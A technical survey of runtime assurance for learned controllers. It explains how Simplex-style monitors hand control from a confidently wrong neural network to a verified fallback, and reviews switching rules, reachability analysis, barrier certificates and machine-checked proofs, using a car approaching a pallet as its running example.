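# Testing the Handoff from Learned Components to Fallback Behaviour When the Learned Component Is Confident but Wrong

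## The parts of a fallback system and how a handoff works

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while a component that nobody has fully verified controls it. A separate monitor watches that component and passes control to a simpler controller when something goes wrong. Engineers developed the idea in the 1990s for industrial and military control systems. They now use it with the neural networks that steer cars, drones and robots, because these networks learn their behaviour from examples and have no complete specification to check them against.

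A car is driving at night toward a loaded pallet lying in its lane. Its detector, a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects, reports with high confidence that the lane is empty. The detector and the planner that relies on it form the *primary*, the learned component that normally controls the car. The car also has a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and a *monitor*, a small program that groups the laser returns into solid objects and compares them with the path the primary has chosen. When the monitor finds a solid object in the path, it operates a *switch* that disconnects the primary from the brakes and steering and connects the *fallback*, which in this car can only brake to a stop. The condition that makes the monitor act is the *trigger*, and the whole sequence, from detecting the pallet to standing still, is the *handoff*.

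The pallet creates a *demand*, an occasion on which the car needs the handoff. This demand is hard to recognise because the detector has made a *confident error*, a wrong output with no sign of doubt. Heavy rain or a dirty lens will often lower a detector's confidence, and a designer can use that drop as a warning, but here the confidence doesn't drop. The planner keeps the car going, as it should when the detector reports an empty lane. Nothing in the primary's output indicates that the fallback is needed, so something else has to trigger the handoff.

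### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The standard design for such systems is the Simplex architecture, which began with the problem of upgrading conventional industrial control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants whose managers were afraid to change their software. One line manager blocked a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the process down. The usual defence against failure, running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them, and even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. The paper calls this the upgrade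 paradox.

Their solution was to let a new controller produce different output from the old one, as long as it keeps the plant out of what they call mishap states, those that involve damage or injury. A trusted "safety unit" sits between the new software and everything else and can lock out a controller that misbehaves. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added whatever bugs they liked, and the changes could make the control better but not worse.

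Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the scheme to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides of the same name summarise the article's argument that a system's reliability depends less on the diversity of its parts than on a simple, dependable core that handles the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008) describes the idea more broadly, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

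Sorting a list is a simple example of the principle. A fast sorting program may have bugs, but it is easy to check that its output holds the same items in the right order. If the check fails, a slower program that has been proved correct can sort the list instead, so the pair never returns a wrong answer. No such check exists for the pallet, because a report of an empty lane looks the same whether or not the lane is empty. The only way to verify the report is to measure the road again.

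Later work applied Simplex to heavier machinery. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) started from the observation that formally verifying all of a machine's control software is often impractical. In work for the US Air Force, described in a 2014 poster, Barron Associates extended the scheme to aircraft, with a protected system at each level of control and several recovery controllers instead of a single fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, builds on a version for perception that closely matches the case of the car and the pallet. In that version, a lidar layer overrides the learned layer when it finds an obstacle that the learned layer has missed. Carmakers have also adopted the general pattern. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as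 an end-to-end AI stack for core driving with a classical safety stack in parallel.

Fallback systems still appeal for the reason Sha and colleagues saw in 1995. Engineers can retrain or replace the learned part without arguing the whole safety case again, because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation. Companies that release new networks faster than anyone can recertify a vehicle need it. The draft also contends that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which separation holds, and that a natural and widely used certification pattern violates them.

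### The five stages of a handoff

A handoff consists of detection, decision, transfer, recovery and return to the primary. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a system small enough to follow through all five stages. It is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. A neural network with 128 hidden neurons keeps the rod upright, and a simple linear controller serves as the fallback. The monitor computes *x*ᵀ*Px* from the state *x*, which consists of two angles and two angular speeds, without examining how the network reaches its commands. The matrix *P* describes an ellipsoid around the upright position. As long as *x*ᵀ*Px* is below 1, the fallback can still bring the rod back upright. The ellipsoid is a cautious estimate of the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback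 can keep the system safe.

A monitor can detect a danger only if the danger affects something the monitor measures. Every 2 milliseconds, the pendulum's monitor checks the state and whether the network has delivered a fresh command. The lidar method behind the system of Bansal and colleagues is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance *x* only if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A low pallet may not meet this condition until the car is close to it.

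In the decision stage, the monitor uses its measurement to decide whether to hand off, and it must decide early enough for the fallback to work. A car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in each tenth of a second that the monitor waits for more evidence. A correct decision can therefore still result in a *missed handoff*, a demand on which the monitor fails to act or acts too late. Proofs of timely switching express this timing requirement as an inequality between the time the handoff needs and the time available.

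During a handoff, the fallback's commands must start reaching the motors or brakes and the primary's must stop. A fallback that has only just started can jolt the system. Sha and colleagues avoided this in planned upgrades by feeding live data to the new controller, watching its output without using it, and connecting the controller only after its output had settled. An emergency leaves no time for that, so the fallback must already be running and be protected from whatever disabled the primary. Nesti and colleagues isolated the two by running them in separate virtual machines on one chip.

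The fallback itself carries out the recovery. For the pendulum, this means returning to the upright position. For an automated vehicle, the goal is the *minimal risk condition*, the stable state, usually a stop, that the vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. The risk is minimal only relative to the options that remain, so the vehicle may stop at the kerb or in the fast lane of a motorway. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that emergency braking may not be safe on a highway. The manoeuvre can itself do harm. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while it was pulling over. Recovery can also fail when the vehicle is damaged. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, deal with physical failures that change how a system responds to its controls, so that a fallback designed soundly for the intact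 system may not work on the damaged one.

Return to the primary receives the least attention of the five parts, and a confident error makes it dangerous. On the pendulum, the network regains control only when *x*ᵀ*Px* has dropped below 0.1, far inside the boundary at which it lost control. This gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly, but it would not protect the car. Suppose the fallback has stopped the car a few metres short of the pallet. The speed is zero, the brakes work and every other measurement of the vehicle's state is normal, but the detector still classifies the lane as empty. A monitor that checked only the vehicle's state would give control back to the network, and the car would set off again. On a second machine, a wheeled rover, Nesti and colleagues required a human operator to acknowledge each safety stop before the network could drive again.

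*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes the automatic alternative, in which control switches in both directions between a fallback and a model that turns camera images and language into a driving path. The fallback is the rule-based traffic planner from CARLA, a driving simulator, and it has access to the true state of every other road user. No fallback on a real road has that access, so recovery is easier in this set-up than it would be in a car.

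### Where the trigger comes from

A designer can take the trigger from the primary's own confidence, from an independent check, or from a person.

Confidence is the easiest signal for a monitor to obtain. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest of these can serve as a confidence value *c*. The monitor hands off to the fallback whenever *c* falls below a threshold τ. A confident error is a wrong output with *c* at or above τ, so the monitor does nothing. Better code would not fix this, because the rule is working as designed. Raising τ catches a few more errors, but it misses the rest and also triggers a handoff on a larger number of correct outputs.

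The usual response is to calibrate the confidence scores, so that 99% of the outputs with a confidence of 99% are right. Calibration helps, but the one wrong output in a hundred has the same score as the others, so the score can't be used to identify it. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, a good monitor would need only a clear understanding of the model's uncertainty. In practice, they report, the methods with provable accuracy are too slow for real-time use, and raw softmax scores are often overconfident. Missed objects are a further problem because a detector typically scores only the objects it lists, so a pallet it misses has no score for a monitor to check.

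People still tend to describe these systems in terms of confidence. In Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes a "policy and safety evaluator" that lets the learned stack drive when it is "very confident" and otherwise goes back to the classical one. This description comes from a keynote speech rather than a specification, and the evaluator may well use independent checks. If it relies only on the learned stack's own confidence, it will fail to detect the pallet.

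An independent check measures the world or the vehicle without relying on the primary's own assessment of either. The pendulum's monitor is one example, because a network's error pushes the rod off balance just as visibly whether the network is confident or uncertain. For perception, Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a network's labelling of a scene with lidar points, and others that look for disagreements between two similar cameras. Such checks can catch confident errors, but mainly geometric ones. Lidar can detect an object without identifying it, and a car that stopped for every detected object would make little progress in traffic. The lidar layer that Bansal and colleagues start from therefore covers only the existence of obstacles.

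It takes some work to establish that a check is independent. On the rover of Nesti and colleagues, the network steers by three lidar distances, and the monitor judges danger from the same three. If the processing step that produces them dropped an obstacle, both would be wrong. For this reason, *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory among the things a safety case for a Simplex system has to examine. The shared fault can also be in software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its map of the scene. All later reasoning may then be formally correct but based on a wrong map, and a monitor that reads the same map will not detect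 the omission.

A person can also trigger the handoff, as when a driver grabs the wheel or a remote operator presses a stop button. Human eyes are an independent sensor, and a person can recognise a pallet, which the lidar program cannot. But the person has to be looking and has to realise in time that the car won't brake, and a primary that reports no doubt gives them no prompt. Ferreira and colleagues warn that switching control back to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction.

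### False alarms and missed handoffs

A monitor can miss a handoff that was needed, or it can raise a *false alarm*, triggering a handoff when the primary was safe. Suppose the lidar program counts any cluster of at least five laser returns as an obstacle. It will detect the pallet early, but it will also brake for plastic bags and puddle spray. If the designer raises the threshold to fifty returns, the program will stop braking for the bags, but it won't detect the pallet until the car is very near. With the same sensor and score, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error either increases the other or leaves it unchanged. Waiting for several alarms in a row has a similar effect, because it filters out brief false signals but delays the handoff.

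Monitors make decisions so often that even a low rate of false rejections adds up quickly. A common measure in research on error detection sets the threshold so that 95% of valid inputs pass, then reports the share of invalid inputs the monitor catches. For a monitor that makes ten decisions a second, rejecting 5% of valid inputs means 1,800 false rejections an hour. If each one triggered a stop, the car would be unusable. A high score on this measure may show that a signal contains useful information, but a vehicle could not operate at that threshold.

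Nesti and colleagues faced the trade-off in a corridor about two metres wide. Their rover slows down and finally stops as obstacles enter a series of safety zones. They kept the side zones small because the walls would have triggered many false stops with larger ones. Small zones were sufficient because the network's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. A faster vehicle would have needed the larger zones and would have stopped falsely more often as a result.

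False alarms on the road are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because a car that brakes hard for nothing creates a hazard for the traffic behind it. Only better information, such as a second sensor that tells bags from pallets, reduces false alarms and missed hazards at the same time. Bansal and colleagues instead make the response to an alarm less drastic. The earlier lidar design could override the primary only with a full stop, and it degraded driving considerably even when the learned layer was right. In their version, the safety layer first sends the primary the constraint that its plan violates and requests a new plan. The fallback acts only if the new plan also fails the check. The check stays as strict as before, but the second attempt uses up some of the time available.

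*Coverage* is the share of the primary's dangerous errors that the monitor catches in time. It has to be read alongside the false alarms the monitor raises to achieve it. Coverage counts only dangerous errors because errors differ in their consequences. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the car drives, but overlooking a pedestrian may kill someone. A monitor that flags nine in ten of all errors could therefore still have poor coverage if the errors it misses are overlooked pedestrians.

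### Code that seldom runs

The system uses the fallback less often as the primary component improves. The code that detects problems, decides whether to switch and transfers control may monitor the system for months but act for only a few seconds, so ordinary operation reveals little about whether it works. Handoffs also tend to happen when the rest of the system is in an unusual condition, such as when a sensor is failing or messages are late, which routine tests do not reproduce.

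The rover shows the difficulty on a small scale. In a normal run it reached the end of its corridor without a safety stop, so Nesti and colleagues had to create hazards to test the protection. They drove the rover towards an obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and they threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands from outside to imitate an attack. The zones then limited the speed, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop. The lidar did not misreport an obstacle in any of these trials, so they show that the stop works when the monitor has correct information, but they do not test an error that the network and the monitor share.

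In their pendulum system, one sufficiently bad command could move the rod from inside the ellipsoid to a point beyond recovery before the monitor's next check. Checking the predicted next state instead of the present one would close this gap. Nesti and colleagues left this check out because computing time was limited, because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and because the event "never occurred during our extensive experiments". That choice is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, and they advise designers to take the possibility of such a command into account. The last reason would be weak for a car, since the handoff exists to handle events that testing did not produce.

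Evidence about handoffs therefore has to come largely from sources other than everyday use, and strong claims about reliability can require thousands of demands. Testers can create demands by *fault injection*, which means deliberately inserting an error to see how the rest of the system responds. They can do so in a *closed-loop test*, where the system's actions change what it meets next, or they can score a monitor on recorded data, where an alarm has no consequences. Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, statistics, simulation results and field observations differ fundamentally in strength, and that engineers should not merge them into a single confidence score. They also observe different things:

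| Kind of evidence | What it can observe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every case that fits the stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold in operation |
| Probability | How strong a claim a given number of demands supports | Whether future demands will resemble past ones |
| Dataset tests | How often a monitor flags errors in recorded data | Whether the flag comes in time, and what happens next |
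| Simulation | The whole handoff in a closed loop, including dangerous cases | How closely the simulator matches the real world |
| Flight and track tests | Real sensors, brakes and delays | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
| Incident records | Demands that arose in real use | Successful handoffs that nobody reported |
| Studies of people taking over | How quickly and how well people respond | How they behave after months of uneventful use |

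## Proving that the switch happens in time

A proof can cover situations that no test has produced, which makes proofs attractive for a fallback that seldom runs. Most proofs about handoffs assume almost nothing about the primary controller, here the learned component. They show that the monitor and the fallback keep the system safe whatever commands that component outputs within the machine's physical limits. A confident error is then no harder to handle than any other bad command, provided that the monitor measures the danger without relying on the learned component.

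### The switching rule

The simplest rule, switching to the fallback only when the monitor predicts a collision, can act too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state machine. In the starting state, the fallback can hold the machine where it is. The primary moves it to a middle state, which is still safe, but from there both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe allows that move, and by the next check the fallback can no longer prevent the failure. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the path from the middle state to the unsafe one may be longer than the monitor looks ahead.

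The monitor has to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe. Miller and colleagues define a set of states *R* as recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the fallback, started anywhere in *R*, keeps the system in *R*. The switching rule lets the primary keep control only if every state it could reach before the next check is in *R*. A system that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it, because the rule keeps it in *R* while the primary has control, and the fallback keeps it there by definition.

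For the car and the pallet, the rule becomes a braking distance. Let *d* be the distance to the pallet, *v* the speed and *b* the fallback's deceleration. Let *T* be the longest time that can pass between a successful check and the moment the brakes take hold, which includes both the wait for the next check and the transfer of control. The primary is still driving during *T*, and it may accelerate at up to *a*. It may keep control only if

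*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*).

The first two terms give the distance the car covers during the delay, and the last gives the distance it needs to stop from the speed it has reached by then. For example, a car might be travelling at 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.4 s and braking at 6 m/s². If the primary holds the car's speed constant, the car travels 15 × 0.4 = 6 m during the delay and needs 15² / 12 = 18.75 m to stop, for a total of 24.75 m. If the primary is allowed to accelerate the car at 3 m/s², the car can travel 6.24 m during the delay and reach 16.2 m/s. It then needs 16.2² / 12 = 21.87 m to stop, for a total of about 28.1 m.

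The difference matters because the car may accelerate when the network reports an empty lane. If the designer sets the trigger at 24.75 m and the car accelerates, it hits the pallet at more than 6 m/s. Under the naive rule, a monitor that only checks for a collision within the next 0.4 s would act about 6 m from the pallet, and the car would hit it at about 12 m/s even if the brakes took hold at once.

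The rule is deliberately cautious. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the primary could give, so it would switch to the fallback at 28.1 m even if the primary had found the pallet and was about to brake gently. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of their three-state machine in which the primary would always return from the middle state by itself. The rule never lets the primary enter that state, so the fallback runs forever for no benefit. As an alternative, they train the switching policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for unsafe states so large that any optimal policy avoids them whenever possible. In their simulated driving and flying scenarios, the trained policy never broke the safety limit and often used the primary over 50% more than the older methods did. However, the theorem covers only optimal policies, and in some scenarios their training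 did not find one.

### Computing the set by reachability analysis

School physics gives a formula for the recoverable set of a car braking on a straight road. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers have to compute an approximation. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) does this with reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states through time instead of a single state.

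The analysis starts from a set of states and moves it forward in short time steps under the fallback's commands. At each step it encloses every state the system could be in within a simple convex shape, and the chain of these shapes is called a flowpipe. If the flowpipe touches no unsafe state, the fallback is safe from every starting state for the period the flowpipe covers. To extend the result to unlimited time, the analysis checks for a fixpoint, where the newest shape lies entirely inside shapes already computed. From then on the system can only reach states the analysis has covered, and together those states form a recoverable set.

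The result depends on an accurate model of the machine and the fallback. Maderbacher and colleagues also consider only systems whose motion follows linear differential equations within each mode of operation. The main drawback is excess caution. Each shape is somewhat larger than the set it encloses, and the excess grows with each step, so the analysis may fail to confirm a fixpoint even though the fallback is safe. The proven region is then smaller than the true one, and the monitor hands off when it doesn't need to.

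Computing time is the other limitation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) analysed a fallback for a small delivery robot whose state consisted of only two numbers, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. Analysing one configuration took about 100 minutes on a laptop, which is acceptable before deployment but too slow for repeating the whole analysis during a drive.

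Maderbacher and colleagues reduce the caution by extending the proven region only where the primary tries to leave it. When the primary proposes a command that would leave the region, the fallback takes over as usual, and the software then analyses the state that the command would have led to. If it can prove the fallback safe from that state, it adds the state and everything reachable from it to the region, and the monitor will not intervene there again. If the proof fails, the software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that steers the system back into the region.

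Some designers skip the recoverable set because it is hard to compute. Miller and colleagues did so in all but the simplest scenario when they built two conventional monitors for comparison. In those scenarios, the monitors checked only whether the primary could soon reach an unsafe state, and the team easily constructed cases in which both let the vehicle enter one. A monitor that computes the wrong set can fail this way even if its reachability software is sophisticated.

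### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate replaces the flowpipe with a single function *h* of the state. The function is negative in every unsafe state and non-negative elsewhere. Under the fallback, it must also satisfy d*h*/d*t* ≥ −σ(*h*), where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. This condition limits how fast *h* can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as *h* approaches zero. The fallback therefore never takes the system from a positive *h* to a negative one, so the states with positive *h* are recoverable.

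Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, turned such a function into a switching test, in a design now known as Barrier-based Simplex. At each check, the monitor takes the command the primary proposes and predicts *h* one control period η ahead with a Taylor expansion:

*ĥ* = *h* + *h*′η + *h*″η²/2 + …

The expansion stops after a fixed number of terms, so the monitor subtracts λ from *ĥ*, where λ is the largest error that the missing terms could cause anywhere in the system's operating range. It hands off if *ĥ* − λ ≤ 0. It also hands off if the state could leave the operating range within one period, because λ is not valid outside that range.

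According to the theorem, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe under this test if the certificate is valid, the model of the dynamics is exact and the error bounds are correct. The 2022 proof has a small gap because it uses the value predicted for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, but *h* could dip below zero and recover in between. This hardly matters in practice with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds, though a strict test would use the lowest value predicted within the period.

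Damare and colleagues tried the method on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar unit, and a conventional controller served as the fallback. The neural network was good enough that it never triggered a handoff in the runs that measured its performance, so they tested the switch by replacing it with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor handed off after 127.4 steps on average. Without the handoff, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after an average of 130.2 steps. The monitor therefore switched about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the limit, which is only slightly earlier than it had to.

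Finding *h* takes most of the effort. One of the two search methods works only for dynamics that can be written as polynomials, and the certificates it found had between 41 and 92 terms. Evaluating such a polynomial during operation takes little computation.

A narrow margin also leaves little room for error in the model. The monitor switched at a voltage 0.46% below the limit, while the model used in the proof differed from the more realistic simulator by up to 0.21%. A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to approximate models with a known error bound and to systems that change between modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges. The average switch still comes only a few control periods before a violation.

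### Checking a stored plan at run time

Reachability analysis and barrier certificates both require a fallback that engineers can verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. In their design the fallback can be a neural network and can even be wrong, because the monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it. Every control step runs as follows:

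1. The primary proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the primary's command and ends with one the system can repeat forever. For the car, the plan might be to follow the primary for one step, then brake to a stop and stay there.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If there are disturbances, it computes all the states the plan could lead to.
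4. If the plan is safe forever, the monitor stores it in place of the old plan. If the plan fails the check or time runs out, the monitor keeps the old plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

In normal driving, the monitor accepts a new plan at every step, so the car carries out the primary's latest command. If the primary's commands would drive the car into the pallet, at some step carrying out the next one would leave it too late to brake. The monitor rejects the plan containing that command, and the car carries out the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake.

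The safety theorem assumes a safe plan at the start, a monitor that never accepts an unsafe plan, and a model that covers every possible disturbance, but it assumes nothing about either controller. A second theorem shows that the monitor never interferes if every command from the primary controller leaves a safe way out, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. In a simulation, Mehmood and colleagues sent 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle towards one another. The aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart under this architecture, while the neural networks alone caused a collision.

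The method requires computation in every control step. If the monitor is too slow, the system remains safe but keeps falling back on old plans unnecessarily. The plan also has to be safe forever, which is easy to show for a parked car and hard for an aircraft that can't stop. Miller and colleagues classify the method as safe only if the recoverable set meets an extra condition. Mehmood and colleagues include permanent safety in their definition of a safe plan, but someone still has to prove it for each machine. In their case studies, they did so with geometric arguments.

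### How often to check and how fast to recover

A monitor that applies the right rule can still act too late if it checks too rarely. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) separates this problem from whether recovery finishes in time. It divides the system's states into four levels of risk: safer, safe, unsafe and bad. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the level depends on how much distance would remain after an emergency stop, measured in seconds of travel at the current speed. In one version, more than three seconds is "safer" and less than one is "bad". The fallback takes over when the level drops to "safe".

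Checks are frequent enough if nothing important can happen unnoticed between two of them. Nigam and Talcott define this in three ways. The strictest definition allows at most one change of level between checks. A looser one lets the system move back and forth between neighbouring levels. The loosest requires only that the system can't enter the bad level and leave it before the next check. Each definition implies the looser ones. The strictest is so complex that Nigam and Talcott automated proofs only for the other two.

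Recovery is fast enough if the fallback always brings the system from "safe" back to "safer" within a fixed number of checks and never passes through "bad" on the way. A system may need to recover any number of times, so a direct proof would have to cover infinitely long histories. The main theorem shows that proving a single recovery succeeds is enough, provided that the checks are frequent enough under any of the definitions and the system can't jump past the level that triggers the handoff.

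They then used software to search for counterexamples, with a check every 0.1 s and a limit of one hour per question. For one version of the pedestrian crossing, the search showed that recovery within four checks could fail. Recovery within five checks was proved, which took about ten minutes. The work also exposed a flaw in their definitions. When a car is almost stationary, the four levels nearly coincide, so they could prove recovery only after counting very slow and very distant cars as "safer".

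The proof was harder for a car following another on a motorway. Assuming that the car in front would brake at no more than 2 m/s², the software proved that the checks were frequent enough. When the limit was 5 or 8 m/s², it found neither a proof nor a counterexample within the hour. Nigam and Talcott describe an emergency stop at 8 m/s² as highly unlikely, but fallbacks exist to handle such rare events.

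### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently after taking over, which makes the proof easier but the machine less useful. Neural Simplex, the variant that Damare and colleagues use, lets the primary regain control. In their version, this happens when the state is far enough from the edge of the operating range and *h* ≥ *m*η|*h*′|, which means that *h* would take at least *m* control periods to reach zero at its present rate of change. Safety does not depend on this rule of thumb, because the monitor tests the primary's next command and can return control to the fallback.

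Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The command that caused the handoff receives a large penalty, so the network becomes less likely to repeat it. Without retraining, the network would produce the same command in the same state and trigger another handoff.

Rapid switching is a problem even if each switch is safe. If control changes at the same boundary in both directions, small movements or sensor noise can make the controllers alternate many times a second, which jolts the machine and wears out its motors. Rapid switching can also make the system unstable, even when each controller would be stable on its own. The textbook remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the active controller stays in control while the disturbance from the switch dies away. A fixed dwell time must be long enough for the slowest recovery, so it usually keeps the fallback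 in control for longer than necessary.

Other designs, like the pendulum of Nesti and colleagues, make the return to the primary depend on the state. Nigam and Talcott let the designer choose a return level several steps safer than the level that triggers the handoff. Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot has entered a small region around its path in which all their fallbacks are stable, and they argue that this makes dwell times unnecessary. The argument holds for switches among the fallbacks, but an unverified primary could still drive the robot straight out of the region again.

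None of these conditions deals with a primary that remains confidently wrong, like the detector that still reports an empty lane after the fallback has stopped the car. At a standstill, the braking inequality requires a distance of only 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36 m, so the monitor may return control again and again, letting the car creep forward until it is about a third of a metre from the pallet. This behaviour never violates the theorem, and a dwell time would only lengthen the pauses between starts.

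### NASA's machine-checked proofs

People make mistakes in proofs, such as the gap in the barrier argument. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, therefore wrote the Simplex pattern in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their work at NASA's Langley Research Center complements the guidance on runtime assurance that NASA and the standards body ASTM have published.

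They proved one general rule that an engineer can apply to a particular machine. The rule uses a safety property *S*, a condition *M* under which the primary may keep control, and a condition *G* under which the fallback can take over successfully. The engineer has to prove three statements:

- At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
- Whenever the primary runs under monitoring from a safe state, *S* still holds afterwards, and so does *M* or *G*.
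- From any state that satisfies *G*, the fallback preserves *S* for as long as it runs.

PVS then guarantees that the whole system is safe, and the primary can remain a black box. In Slagel and colleagues' first example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stay at least a distance *D* from a wall at position *W*. The primary may choose any acceleration up to *A*, and the fallback brakes at *A*. For *G*, they require that the vehicle has covered at most half of the available distance *W* − *D* and that its speed is at most √(*A*(*W* − *D*)). Stopping from that speed takes *v*²/(2*A*), which is the other half. They did not know in advance how often the monitor had to check, and found the limit while working on the proof.

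Slagel, White and colleagues apply the method to drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. In one example, two drones fly straight towards each other, and the fallback moves one sideways until they are a distance *D* apart. The primary may keep control while the gap exceeds *D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)), where *V* is the top speed of each drone, τ is the time between checks and *A* is the sideways acceleration. The formula has the same structure as the braking rule, since the gap has to cover the wait for the next check and the manoeuvre. With *D* = 50 m, *V* = 20 m/s, *A* = 4 m/s² and a check every half second, the sideways move takes 5 s and the drone has to start it when the other is still 270 m away.

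The drone paper adds two rules about returning control to the primary. One extends the safety guarantee to systems that switch in both directions. The other shows that the system can return to a state in which the primary is allowed to take control, but it proves this only for at least one run of the program, not for every run. Slagel and colleagues say that their proofs cover the pattern, not the many difficulties of deploying it in an industrial system.

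### Certifying recovery and choosing among fallbacks

Work from late 2026 tries to let the primary come closer to the limit before the monitor intervenes. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) certify only the recovery. They compute a tube of states, of radius *r*, around the path the fallback would follow. Inside the tube, the system's distance to that path shrinks at a rate of at least γ. Wind and model errors can push the system outwards, but the guarantee holds if the push is no stronger than γ*r*. The monitor calculates the last moment at which the system would still be inside the tube and switches by then, leaving the primary's commands unchanged until it does.

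Berrueta and colleagues' main simulation happens to test confident error. A quadrotor had to fly past an obstacle whose surface was between 0.66 and 0.80 m from its centre along each axis. The primary planned its route as if this distance were only 0.30 m, and the fallback assumed the full 0.80 m. They compared three forms of protection over 20 flights. A standard barrier filter, which corrected the primary's commands but used the same 0.30 m, collided every time. A filter that blended the primary's commands with the fallback's never collided and took 6.7 s on average. Switching at the tube also avoided every collision and took 5.2 s, but it passed closer to the obstacle, at 0.15 m instead of 0.23 m.

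The filter's failure is the most relevant result for confident errors. The filter kept the quadrotor out of the region it was set to avoid, but that region was too small because it came from the same wrong belief as the primary's plan. The other methods succeeded because the fallback had the correct upper bound on the obstacle's size. The gusts in the trials exceeded the theorem's limit, so the 20 safe flights are partly experimental evidence beyond what the proof covers.

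Berrueta and colleagues also ran a simplified version on a full-size racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive line to a conservative one. The handoff took half a second, and the monitor had to ensure that the car would be inside the tube when it ended. To keep the computation fast, the onboard software estimated this with a first-order approximation of the quantities in the theorem. The proof covers a single switch, and returning to the primary would need its own certified condition.

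Jäger and colleagues widen the limits by letting the monitor choose among several fallbacks. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. One fallback drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered faster. The primary could keep control as long as either fallback could recover from the predicted next state. During a recovery, the monitor could start with the slow fallback and change to the fast one when the state allowed it. The choice took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a control period of 50 ms.

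The tests reversed the primary's steering commands, first in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. Looking one control period ahead was enough there, as the theory predicts, and in thousands of runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m, within the 1 m limit. With the same look-ahead, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 m in a more realistic simulator that added wheel slip and sensor noise, and the real robot strayed by up to 11 m. Looking ten periods ahead was enough in the more realistic simulator, but on the real robot the pair of fallbacks still broke the limit three times. Only a look-ahead of fifteen periods, or 0.75 s, kept every configuration within the limit on the test circles.

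The theorem was correct, but the robot did not move as the equations assumed. Jäger and colleagues found by trial the look-ahead that worked, so the safety claim for the real robot rests more on those trials than on the proof. They propose adding wheel slip and actuator delays to the model, which would let them prove the margin again.

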